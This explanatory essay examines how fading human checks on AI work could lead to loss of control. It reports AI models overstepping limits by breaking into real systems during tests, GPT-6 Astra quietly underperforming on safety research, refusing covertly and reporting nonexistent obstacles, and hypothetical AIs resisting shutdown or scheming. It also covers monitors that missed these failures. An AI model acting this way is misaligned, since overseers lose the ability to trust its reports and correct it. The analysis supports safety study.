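Sometimes the test is at fault, rather than the AI or its reviewer. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, but its correct code still failed it. In a real company, somebody with the authority to change the test would have to read the report. Otherwise, the agents that cheated would keep getting better results than the one that didn't.

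## How could unchecked work end in a loss of human control?

An unchecked error leads to a loss of control only if people can't fix the problem afterwards, perhaps because an AI system is working to stop them or because nobody remembers how to manage without the system.

People could lose control suddenly, if a misaligned AI has access to something important and uses it while nobody is checking its work. They could also lose control slowly, by handing over so many decisions that they can't take them back. If AI does the safety research on its own successors, it could pass its faults on to them, which would make both kinds of loss more likely.

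### Access that nobody reviews

Suppose the software company lets its AI send updates straight to customers' computers. The AI works well for two years, so the company stops reading the logs. If the AI is misaligned, it could now hide a flaw in every customer's system and later use those flaws to copy itself, steal money or shut the computers down.

Ending human checks makes it less likely that anyone will notice flaws in the AI's work in time, but a loss of control also requires other conditions. The AI needs a goal that the flaws would help it achieve and enough ability to carry out a long plan, and ending the checks provides neither. Automatic checks also have to miss the flaws. Finally, the damage has to be beyond repair, or the AI has to be able to stop people repairing it. Otherwise the company suffers a serious but temporary setback, and its customers get their computers back.

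An AI could resist human control without having a hostile goal. Growiec and Prettner draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruptions. An AI whose goal is to maximise a company's sales might resist a shutdown because it can't sell anything while it is off.

No AI has caused a catastrophe like this, but some have broken into real systems without permission. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, all during security tests. In each test, a version of Claude was asked to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret text. It was told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most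 Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Anthropic then reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

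The models were reckless, but they don't seem to have been trying to gain power. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the task. The models were also following test instructions to attack something, which few customers give. The incidents therefore show that a capable AI with unexpected access can do real damage, but they don't show that it would use that access for its own purposes.

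Failures can also go unnoticed for months. One of the four happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. A second search covered about 481 million records, far more than people could read, so Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

Anthropic then tested whether its automatic monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the internet was simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. An AI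 checker may do better if it sees what another AI did before it sees the explanation.

### Would smaller failures give enough warning?

One objection to the sudden route is that smaller failures will come first and people will learn from them, as airlines and aircraft makers have learned from crashes. OpenAI's recent behaviour partly supports this. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter security requirements. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes another incident, on September 20, in which an agent in training got around its isolation from the internet and reached a public chatbot. An automatic monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended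 training and some other work with its most powerful models until it had added precautions.

The company also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done. These decisions were expensive and followed failures far short of a catastrophe.

But this kind of learning depends on people finding the small failures, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own. It also depends on people having time to react. Two and a half hours was soon enough when the agent had only reached a chatbot, but might not have been if the agent had been copying itself to other computers. The hardest case is a misaligned AI that behaves well until it expects to succeed, because it would produce few small failures to learn from.

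Researchers disagree about how likely that case is. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a paper in which Anthropic researchers asked models the same questions many times. The models' wrong answers became more scattered as the tasks got harder, whereas a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. The researchers predict that AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If they are right, the sudden route is less likely, because an AI that keeps changing direction would struggle to carry out a long plan.

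Kinne objects that the researchers could measure consistency only on tasks with known right answers, so their results are weak evidence about the open-ended work where oversight matters most. The security incidents are another reason for caution. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the models worked towards the same goal for most of that time. Their testers had given them that goal, but the incidents suggest that AI can already pursue a goal for long enough to do serious harm.

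For now, AI models' limited ability may be the main protection against a loss of control. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, so it isn't strong evidence in either direction.

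If they are right, this protection will disappear as AI improves. If the economic argument is also right, firms will stop checking at the same time and for the same reason, so a misaligned AI would face fewer checks just as it became able to do serious damage.

### Handing over too much to take back

People could lose control gradually, without a dramatic betrayal by AI. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a world where AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, which it could do by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report. The figures would look the same either way. At first people notice such problems and correct the targets. But as the systems become more complicated, people need AI to find the problems too, and eventually nobody can tell whether the figures still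 reflect what people wanted.

Christiano's essay also describes how a slow loss of control could lead to a sudden one. Some AI systems might learn to seek influence and behave well while that helps them get it. If a war or a natural disaster then causes some systems to fail, others take advantage, and people can't restore order because they depend on the same systems for everything else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever seeks power. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Firms therefore have to sell things that people want, and governments need the taxes that people pay. If AI does most of the work, people earn less and have less to spend.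 A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can use their profits to influence its laws.

People might not notice that they are losing control, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while consumers' share of spending falls from 70% to 7%. Consumers would spend twice as much as before but have only a tenth of their former influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until people can't afford what they need to live.

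Unchecked work is only part of this mechanism. A company could check every decision its AI makes and still need only a tenth of its former staff, so better checking would not stop wages from falling. Checking matters more for people's ability to reverse the change, because those who regularly check a system are more likely to understand it and might be able to run things without it.

A city that lets AI plan its bus routes can go back to its old method after a year because its human planners still work there. After fifteen years, those planners may have retired, and other AI systems may set the traffic lights, road charges and school opening times to fit the buses. People could still switch off the bus-planning AI, but that would disrupt everything that depends on it. Each of these decisions may have been sensible when the city made it. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this kind of process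 "erosion of control" and treats it separately from the dangers of AI agents escaping human control and AI rapidly improving itself.

Human skill could start to decline before AI can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. If students avoid transport planning because they expect the job to disappear, the city may be unable to find planners and have to use AI.

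### Is dependence the same as losing control?

People depend on many technologies they don't understand. Hardly anyone could rebuild the electricity grid, and a city without power would soon be in serious trouble, but it would be strange to say that people have lost control to the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating to AI is not in itself disempowerment, because people may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the system or change the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment would require people to lose every realistic way of regaining their influence.

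This is a good reason not to treat every delegation as a step towards catastrophe. But unlike the grid, AI can take over the decisions about how to run things. Engineers and regulators decide how the grid works, and voters can put pressure on them. If AI did the engineers' work, wrote the regulations and advised the politicians on whether to change them, people could keep the legal right to decide but no longer understand the decisions well enough to use it.

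So the slow route requires people to depend on AI in many important areas at once and to lose the knowledge and institutions they would need to change course. The systems must also drift away from what people want, since an arrangement that people can't reverse is much less dangerous if it keeps serving them well.

There is little evidence that this has begun. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They argue that AI will be different because earlier machines replaced particular tasks, while AI could compete with people at almost all mental work. They may be right, but the past record doesn't support their argument, and their figures predate the widespread use of AI agents. A large and lasting fall in the workers' share would be early evidence for it. Researchers could also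 study whether people had lost the ability to change course by measuring how long hospitals, banks and cities could keep working with their AI systems switched off.

### AI that works on its successors

AI companies use AI to help make later models safe. Suppose one model writes tests for dishonesty in the next model, but the tests miss one kind of lie. The next model passes despite telling such lies, and then helps write the tests for its successor. A fault could survive several generations this way, even if no model was trying to preserve it.

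How long a fault survives across generations of AI systems depends on how often people or other checks find it. A fault with a 50% chance of being found in each generation has a 12.5% chance of surviving three generations, while one with a 10% chance of being found has a 73% chance. The real danger could be greater, because a fault that weakens the tests becomes harder to find.

There is now evidence that a model can do worse at safety research in particular. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One of their projects was stuck for days until they switched to another model. The company published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

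*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, describes the main experiment. OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, but varied the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

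Open refusals explained only a small part of the gap:

| Attempts included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to hold back | 4.7 |
| Also without any sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that Astra did less when it had ethical doubts about the work. Much safety research looks suspicious out of context. To test a monitor, for example, researchers may train a model to evade it. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half. The company found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it couldn't rule out motives that Astra hadn't written down.

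The cause of bad work matters less if nobody knows the work is bad. When a model hides its refusal, researchers don't know they need to find another way to do the work, and they could conclude that a useful method doesn't work. In extracts quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI says its monitors did not flag this behaviour as misalignment. In everyday use at the company, Astra's reasoning showed it deciding to hold back without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low, since Astra often did less without stating that it had decided to.

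People discovered the problem because they were still working closely enough with Astra to be frustrated by it, and had another model to compare it with. If AI had been running the whole project, a report that the work was stuck might have looked like an ordinary difficulty. The gap also grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One automatic grader used at that stage gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for refusing openly or doing the work in full. OpenAI couldn't establish whether this grader caused the problem, but the finding shows how a faulty AI grader could shape the next model.

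Training a model to have good values might not solve this. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained several models on different sets of written principles. One set described a virtuous agent with dignity and independent judgement, and another described an agent that accepts human authority. With more training on the first set, the models showed more attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as a preference for freedom from constant human monitoring. The models trained to accept human authority showed the fewest of these attitudes and behaviours, but were the most willing to help people do harm.

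The paper's title goes well beyond these results. The models were much less capable than today's leading systems, and wanting less monitoring is far from taking over. But Astra's behaviour and these experiments point to the same difficulty. An AI with its own moral views may act on them against the people checking it, but without such views it may help anyone who asks.

Faster research would leave people less time to find such faults before the next model arrives. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI's help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic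 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can't examine most of the reasons for these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. This review may be useful, but it is not an independent check.

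### Combining the probabilities

Growiec and Prettner offer a simple way to see how much competitive pressure could matter. They call the worst outcome "doom", meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and split its probability into four parts:

- *p1* is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. This is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
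- *p2* is the chance that, if it arrives, AI takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- *p3* is the chance that an AI that takes over is misaligned from the start.
- *p4* is the chance that an AI that takes over with good goals is not *corrigible*, meaning that it won't correct its goals if they turn out to be wrong or circumstances change.

The total is then

*p(doom)* = *p1·p2·p3* + *p1·p2*·(1 − *p3*)·*p4*

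The first part covers AI that is misaligned when it takes over, and the second covers AI that starts well and goes wrong later. Competition mainly affects *p2*, because firms and governments that keep people in charge may lose to those that don't. To see the effect, suppose *p1* is 0.8, *p3* is 0.3 and *p4* is 0.2. These inputs are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If competition raises *p2* from 0.2 to 0.6, the outcomes change like this:

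| Outcome | *p2* = 0.2 | *p2* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI doesn't arrive | 20% | 20% |
| It arrives and people keep control | 64% | 32% |
| It takes over and things go well | 9% | 27% |
| It takes over and doom follows | 7% | 21% |

The chance of doom triples because *p2* multiplies both parts of the formula. The chance of a good takeover triples too, which helps explain why some people would hand over control on purpose.

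Competition matters much less if AI is reliably aligned. If *p3* and *p4* were both 0.01, the same increase in *p2* would raise the chance of doom from about 0.3% to 1%. A 1% chance would still be a serious risk to accept for all of humanity, but improving alignment could reduce it much further than preserving human review could.

*p2* is the chance that people can no longer intervene at all, which goes further than work being unchecked. Nobody has measured how much an increase in unchecked work would raise *p2*, so the increase from 0.2 to 0.6 is an assumption. The formula also treats every misaligned takeover as ending in doom, which might be too pessimistic. It leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which makes the total too low.

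The four probabilities may also affect one another. If people stop checking AI work because they can't afford to, they may miss signs of misalignment during development. If this raises *p3* to 0.5 while *p2* rises to 0.6, the chance of doom is 29%, compared with 21% if only *p2* rises. But people might instead hand over more decisions because they have good reason to trust AI. If *p2* rises to 0.6 but *p3* falls to 0.1 and *p4* to 0.05, the chance of doom stays at 7%, although AI is three times as likely to take over.

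## Is it a mistake to trust a system that is better than you?

Firms may stop checking AI work because checks cost too much, but a better reason would be that the AI makes better decisions than they do. Most people already defer to experts for this reason. Airline passengers don't ask the pilot to justify the landing speed, and a patient who overrules her surgeon is usually making a mistake. If deferring to AI is right for the same reason, some of the decline in checking is good.

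### Letting a better judge decide

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends the service conception of authority. On this theory, an authority deserves obedience when people act better, by the standards that already apply to them, if they follow its orders than if they follow their own judgement. A hiker who obeys a mountain guide is more likely to reach the hut, so she has good reason to obey. Raz also holds that the guide's order should replace her own reasons, rather than be weighed alongside them. The guide has already allowed for the weather, so if she weighs it against the guide's route, she counts it twice.

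The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this argument from actions to beliefs, as *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) explains. She argues that if someone else is more likely to be right about a subject, people should adopt that person's belief instead of relying on their own reasons.

Suppose an AI reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, a junior doctor reads 70 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 34 scans, and the AI is right on 27 of those. The doctor gets 90 scans right if she always accepts the AI's answer, but only 80 if she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements. She is right in about one in five disagreements, so overruling the AI helps only if she can pick out the ones in which she is probably right.

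*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) rejects "AI preemptionism", the view that an AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons. Users may assume that a very accurate AI has already considered everything they know. The AI may also show none of the hesitation that would make them suspicious of a human expert. And if it gives no reasons, a doctor who has stopped thinking about the case has no basis for reasoning about it.

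Lange proposes that people treat the AI's answer as a strong reason to weigh alongside their own. They should still defer to the AI by default, but hold back when the question is outside the area where it has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable person or AI disagrees, or when they have evidence the AI probably didn't consider.

In the scan example, the doctor should rarely overrule the AI, but her opinion is still informative. The AI is right 95% of the time when they agree and 79% of the time when they disagree. The 34 disagreements contain seven of the AI's ten errors, so those 34 scans are the ones to send to a specialist. The doctor can identify them only if she keeps her own opinion.

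This benefit shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time, it and the doctor would still disagree on about 30 scans in 100, but a specialist would have to examine about 43 disagreements to find one AI error. The doctor would also have to read every scan herself, which takes the time the AI was supposed to save. Lange's last exception is risky too, because people who overturn a correct answer often believe they have information the AI lacks.

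People sensibly believe a thermometer over their own sense of how warm a room is, although it has no expertise. An AI could likewise deserve trust even if some philosophers are right to object to calling it an authority, and even if, as *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues, accurate predictions don't amount to genuine expertise. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) discusses what people might still owe a better judge if Zagzebski is wrong that the judge's view should replace their own reasons. A hospital can leave that question open, but it needs to know whether its patients do better when doctors defer to the AI.

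### What overruling costs

Human corrections sometimes clearly make results worse. In the AMIE study, doctors' edits worsened more of the AI's diagnoses than they improved. The patients were actors, but if they had been real, a rule giving doctors the last word would have harmed more people than it helped. Anyone who defends such a rule for the sake of human control has to justify that harm.

Nick Bostrom takes the argument furthest in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Principle of epistemic deference*, an online reference entry that cites the book, describes the principle as the view that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than people's, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible.

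These arguments are mostly based on ordinary errors, and the risk of a rare disaster can reverse their conclusion. Suppose a country could save 1,000 lives a year by letting a medical AI decide without doctors, but this added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that killed ten million people. The expected gains and losses would be equal. Deferring to the AI would save an average of 900 lives a year if the chance were 1 in 100,000, but lose 9,000 a year if it were 1 in 1,000. The moral case for deference therefore depends on the probability of such a disaster, which nobody could learn by waiting for one to happen.

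### Grounds that don't come from the AI

Under Raz's theory, people are justified in following an authority only if they can also form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. Placani, who explains this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, thinks it is a problem for the theory. It is an even bigger problem for deference to AI, because people need grounds for believing both that the AI is better than they are and that it is honest.

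The AI can't supply those grounds by vouching for itself, because an honest system and a dishonest one would both claim to be honest. A second AI can help only if people have independent grounds for trusting it. At some point they need evidence they can assess themselves, as when the hiker who can't judge the guide's route finds out how many of the guide's earlier parties came home.

How much a good record proves depends mainly on its length. If a system fails once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance that it gets through 3,000 tasks without failing is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So someone who has seen 3,000 tasks without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the failure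 rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

How long that takes varies enormously. In this table, the figure for rides comes from Waymo's driverless taxis, and the figures for updates and loans are illustrative:

| Decision | Number a year | Time to collect three million |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi rides | 26 million | About 6 weeks |
| One company's software updates | 120,000 | 25 years |
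| One bank's loans | 10,000 | 300 years |
| A country's annual budget | 1 | 3 million years |

Even these times are optimistic. The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure, but a bad loan can take years to default. It also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers replace their models every few months. An earlier model's record is some evidence about its successor, but new faults can appear, as happened with GPT-6 Astra and safety research.

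The most demanding assumption is that future conditions will resemble the trials, and it is where a track record is weakest as evidence of honesty. If a misaligned AI behaves well for as long as people can stop it, three million clean trials don't show how it will behave once people can no longer stop it.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo's taxis show that people can have good grounds for deferring to a machine. No person approves each manoeuvre. Fortune reported in November 2026 on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. By that estimate, insisting on human drivers for the sake of control would have led to more than five times as many injury crashes.

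The analysis is Waymo's own, but outsiders can test it because injury crashes leave police reports and insurance claims. Injury crashes are also common enough to count. Deaths are much rarer. If the cars had caused none in 270 million miles, then by the rule of three, people could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Ordinary American driving kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even a perfect record would barely show that the cars were less deadly.

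The cars' excellent average over hundreds of millions of miles is also weaker evidence of how they handle unusual conditions. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

But this failure was easy to see, and a single car's mistake could harm only the people near it. California could withdraw its trust in the cars on freeways while they kept running on city streets. (A fault in the software that every car shares could do much more damage, so even driving is not entirely safe in this way.)

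Deferring to AI is much harder to justify when its failures are rare, hidden or unlimited in their effects. A company gets only one attempt at a ten-year strategy. If an AI steers scientists away from a promising idea, nobody sees the discovery they would have made, whereas a false proof may be easy to expose. A government can lose a war or wreck its currency through one decision. If AI also advises the government on AI regulation, a bad adviser could weaken the institutions that would otherwise remove it.

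Governments may still be right to defer to AI on some tasks. A city could let AI schedule rubbish collection, since residents will complain within days if their rubbish isn't collected. The same city would have much weaker grounds for letting AI decide how to run its elections, even if the AI were equally capable at both.

### Letting the AI ask

An organisation can also defer to AI on most decisions and keep people involved in the risky ones. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an AI that chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask for help. At the same time, a person chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asked and the person chose to oversee.

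Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the person doesn't lose if the AI gains by acting alone instead of asking. The game must be a *potential game*, in which a single shared score tracks what either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. The person also must not benefit simply from being asked more often. A designer can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, but the guarantee is then almost automatic, because anything good for the AI is by definition good for the person.

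An overseer who is much worse at a task can still prevent harm if they can recognise danger. In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a grid containing lava, which it had not encountered in training. Touching lava carried a penalty of 50 points for both players, while asking and overseeing carried penalties of 0.1 points each. Ignoring any points lost to a detour, the combined 0.2-point penalty for getting help was therefore worth accepting whenever the next move had more than a 0.4% chance of ending in lava. The overseer didn't know where the robot was going and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one, but lava violations still fell from about 15% to zero. The players ended up asking and overseeing about 28% of the time.

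A second experiment used language models for both players, the AI and the overseer, on office and household tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. In scenarios they hadn't trained on, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

However, the model assumes much of what people would need to establish. Overman and Bayati decided in advance which steps were risky, and oversight made those steps safe whenever the AI asked and the overseer responded. Real people are less dependable, as Anthropic's permission experiment showed.

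The person in the game also cannot intervene when the AI acts alone. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an AI ask voluntarily. But a misaligned AI would not share the person's reward, and it might choose not to ask when asking mattered most.

### Preparing to hand over

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects deference to go much further. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he argues that as AI improves, refusing to defer to it will become less and less competitive. Eventually AI might do virtually all the work of building and aligning its successors, and make the strategic decisions about how to manage the risks. He thinks handing over this work in a hurry would be very dangerous and having more time would be much better, but he wants developers to prepare because they may have to do it anyway.

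His main recommendation is to hand over to AI that is only a little more capable than the job requires. He expects weaker systems to be easier to oversee and less likely to be *scheming*, which means secretly working against their developers while appearing cooperative. Waiting for a more capable AI also might not save much time. Suppose people need three months to prepare the handover, and the AI then does work that would take them 20 months. An AI working at 20 times human speed would finish in one month, and one working at 500 times human speed would finish in about a day. The faster AI shortens the whole process only from four months to a little over three, because the human preparation still takes three months.

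The AI would also have to be aligned on work that is hard to check, such as deciding how to handle the risks from AI. Greenblatt suggests testing it in fields that people understand better, or asking it to reproduce unpublished research. Developers could also train models with weaker and stronger human oversight and measure how far good behaviour extends beyond the tasks that people could check. They could run a long trial too. If the AI will work for five months after the handover at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial covers about four years of human work.

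But somebody has to judge the results of that trial, and Greenblatt acknowledges that in some fields people would need many months or even years to check a project of that size. His plan therefore has the original problem at its most important step. He also leaves scheming for developers to solve separately, although he considers it a large part of the difficulty. A scheming AI could deliberately pass his tests.

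He hopes for a "basin of good deference", in which the first AI is good enough to make its successors better aligned and wiser, but he isn't certain that one exists. He guesses that if the handover begins well, the AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead, though he puts a question mark after the figure. He also worries that any AI capable enough for the job might already be extremely powerful.

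Greenblatt notes that deferring to AI earlier would presumably save people who would otherwise die of disease or old age. That is a real reason to hand over early, but only if the AI is trustworthy. Recent evidence is discouraging, because Astra quietly did worse at safety research, the work Greenblatt would hand over. Redwood Research called that behaviour concerning but thought it unlikely that ambitious goals were behind it.

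### Safer than the people it replaces?

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, sets a standard that is easier to meet. He asks only whether a handover would be safer than keeping people in charge, not whether it would be safe in absolute terms. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and approve work they haven't understood. Clymer would hand over control if the AI was at least as trustworthy as the people it replaced and more capable than them at everything the job required.

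Capability is the easier condition to test. Developers could, for example, remove a year of safety research from an AI's training data and see whether it rediscovered the results. Clymer combines several kinds of evidence for trustworthiness. Developers could look for signs that the AI was only pretending to be aligned. They could have AI agents monitor one another, so that misbehaving agents would have to coordinate without raising an alarm, and reward agents for exposing one another's misconduct. A supervised AI could also research whether the handover was wise, while people sampled its records to see whether it had considered their objections.

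After that, each AI would hand over to a slightly more capable one. As with the chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied, every step has to succeed. Clymer hopes that errors won't build up, because each generation could correct small faults in the next, but he doesn't know whether alignment corrects itself in this way.

One objection is that people who can't recognise good safety research can't train an AI to produce it. If they reward whatever convinces them, the AI may learn to be convincing without doing good research. Clymer answers that they can train it to reason and respond to evidence as careful people do, and then let it reason for longer than they could. That might work, but they would still be relying on the AI's good habits carrying over from problems people can check to problems nobody can check.

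Detecting pretence is also difficult. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding signs of scheming, they may teach it to hide those signs. Discarding a model that the detector flags and training another in a different way is safer. Suppose half of 100 models are scheming, and the detector catches 80% of those with no false alarms. Sixty models pass, and ten of them are scheming, so the share of scheming models falls from 50% to about 17%. Running the same detector again would not remove the last ten if it can't detect their kind of scheming.

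An AI could also be sincere in every test and still make terrible decisions about problems that none of the tests resembled. Similarly, a kind and honest accountant might run a hospital badly, because the new job requires judgement that accounting never tested.

Clymer's comparison also becomes easier to pass as human oversight gets worse. Suppose a company's researchers can find 40% of the serious faults in a new model today, but only 5% after two years of approving work without reading it. An AI that finds 10% would fail the comparison today and pass it in two years without improving. A company that plans to use this test should measure its researchers while they are still good at the work, and hold the AI to that standard.

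## What could laws, insurance and joint limits do?

A law, an insurance policy or an agreement between companies can keep a firm checking AI work only if it changes what the firm gains or loses by checking, the competition the firm faces, or both.

Few of the main proposals were in force in early December 2026:

| Response | Status | Target |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to design high-risk AI for human oversight | Law, applies from December 2027 | Firm's calculation |
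| Colorado right to a human review | Law, applies from January 2027 | Firm's calculation |
| California rule that a clinician must decide to deny care | In force since January 2025 | Firm's calculation |
| Compulsory insurance or capital for AI agents | Proposal | Firm's calculation |
| Public funding for checking | Proposal | Firm's calculation |
| Illinois audits of large AI developers | Law, audits start in 2028 | Both |
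| A wait before a new AI model helps build the next | Proposal | Competition |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact" between governments | Proposal | Competition |
| Microsoft's code of conduct for its models | Draft | Neither |

Requiring every rival to check AI work also changes the competition, provided that firms can't profit by ignoring the requirement. In the two-firm game, a firm gained 4 by stopping its checks, so an expected penalty above 4 would make stopping unprofitable. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be above 40.

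### Duties to keep a person in charge

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known duty of this kind. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, lending, education and policing. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively" for as long as they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

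This duty mainly concerns design. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read each output, and it lets the amount of oversight vary with the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person for police and border control, though.

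None of this applied yet in December 2026. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August, but the EU postponed it with an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the main obligations for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

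Colorado's law is narrower but more specific about what a reviewer must do. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), people can ask for "meaningful human review" when AI contributed to a decision to refuse them a job, loan, home, insurance policy or similar opportunity. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. They must look at the available evidence, understand the main factors behind the AI's output, and not simply default to it.

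Reviewing decisions only on request keeps the cost down. Suppose a lender's AI decides 100,000 applications and rejects 30,000, and 5% of the rejected applicants ask for a review. At $50 each, those 1,500 reviews cost $75,000, while reviewing every application would cost $5 million. Applicants who complain may also have information the AI lacked, such as the fact that it confused them with somebody else. But these reviews miss errors that nobody complains about, and they happen only after the decision.

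The firm must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If firms can argue that a review is unreasonable whenever it costs more than it saves them, the duty will be weakest where checking is no longer profitable.

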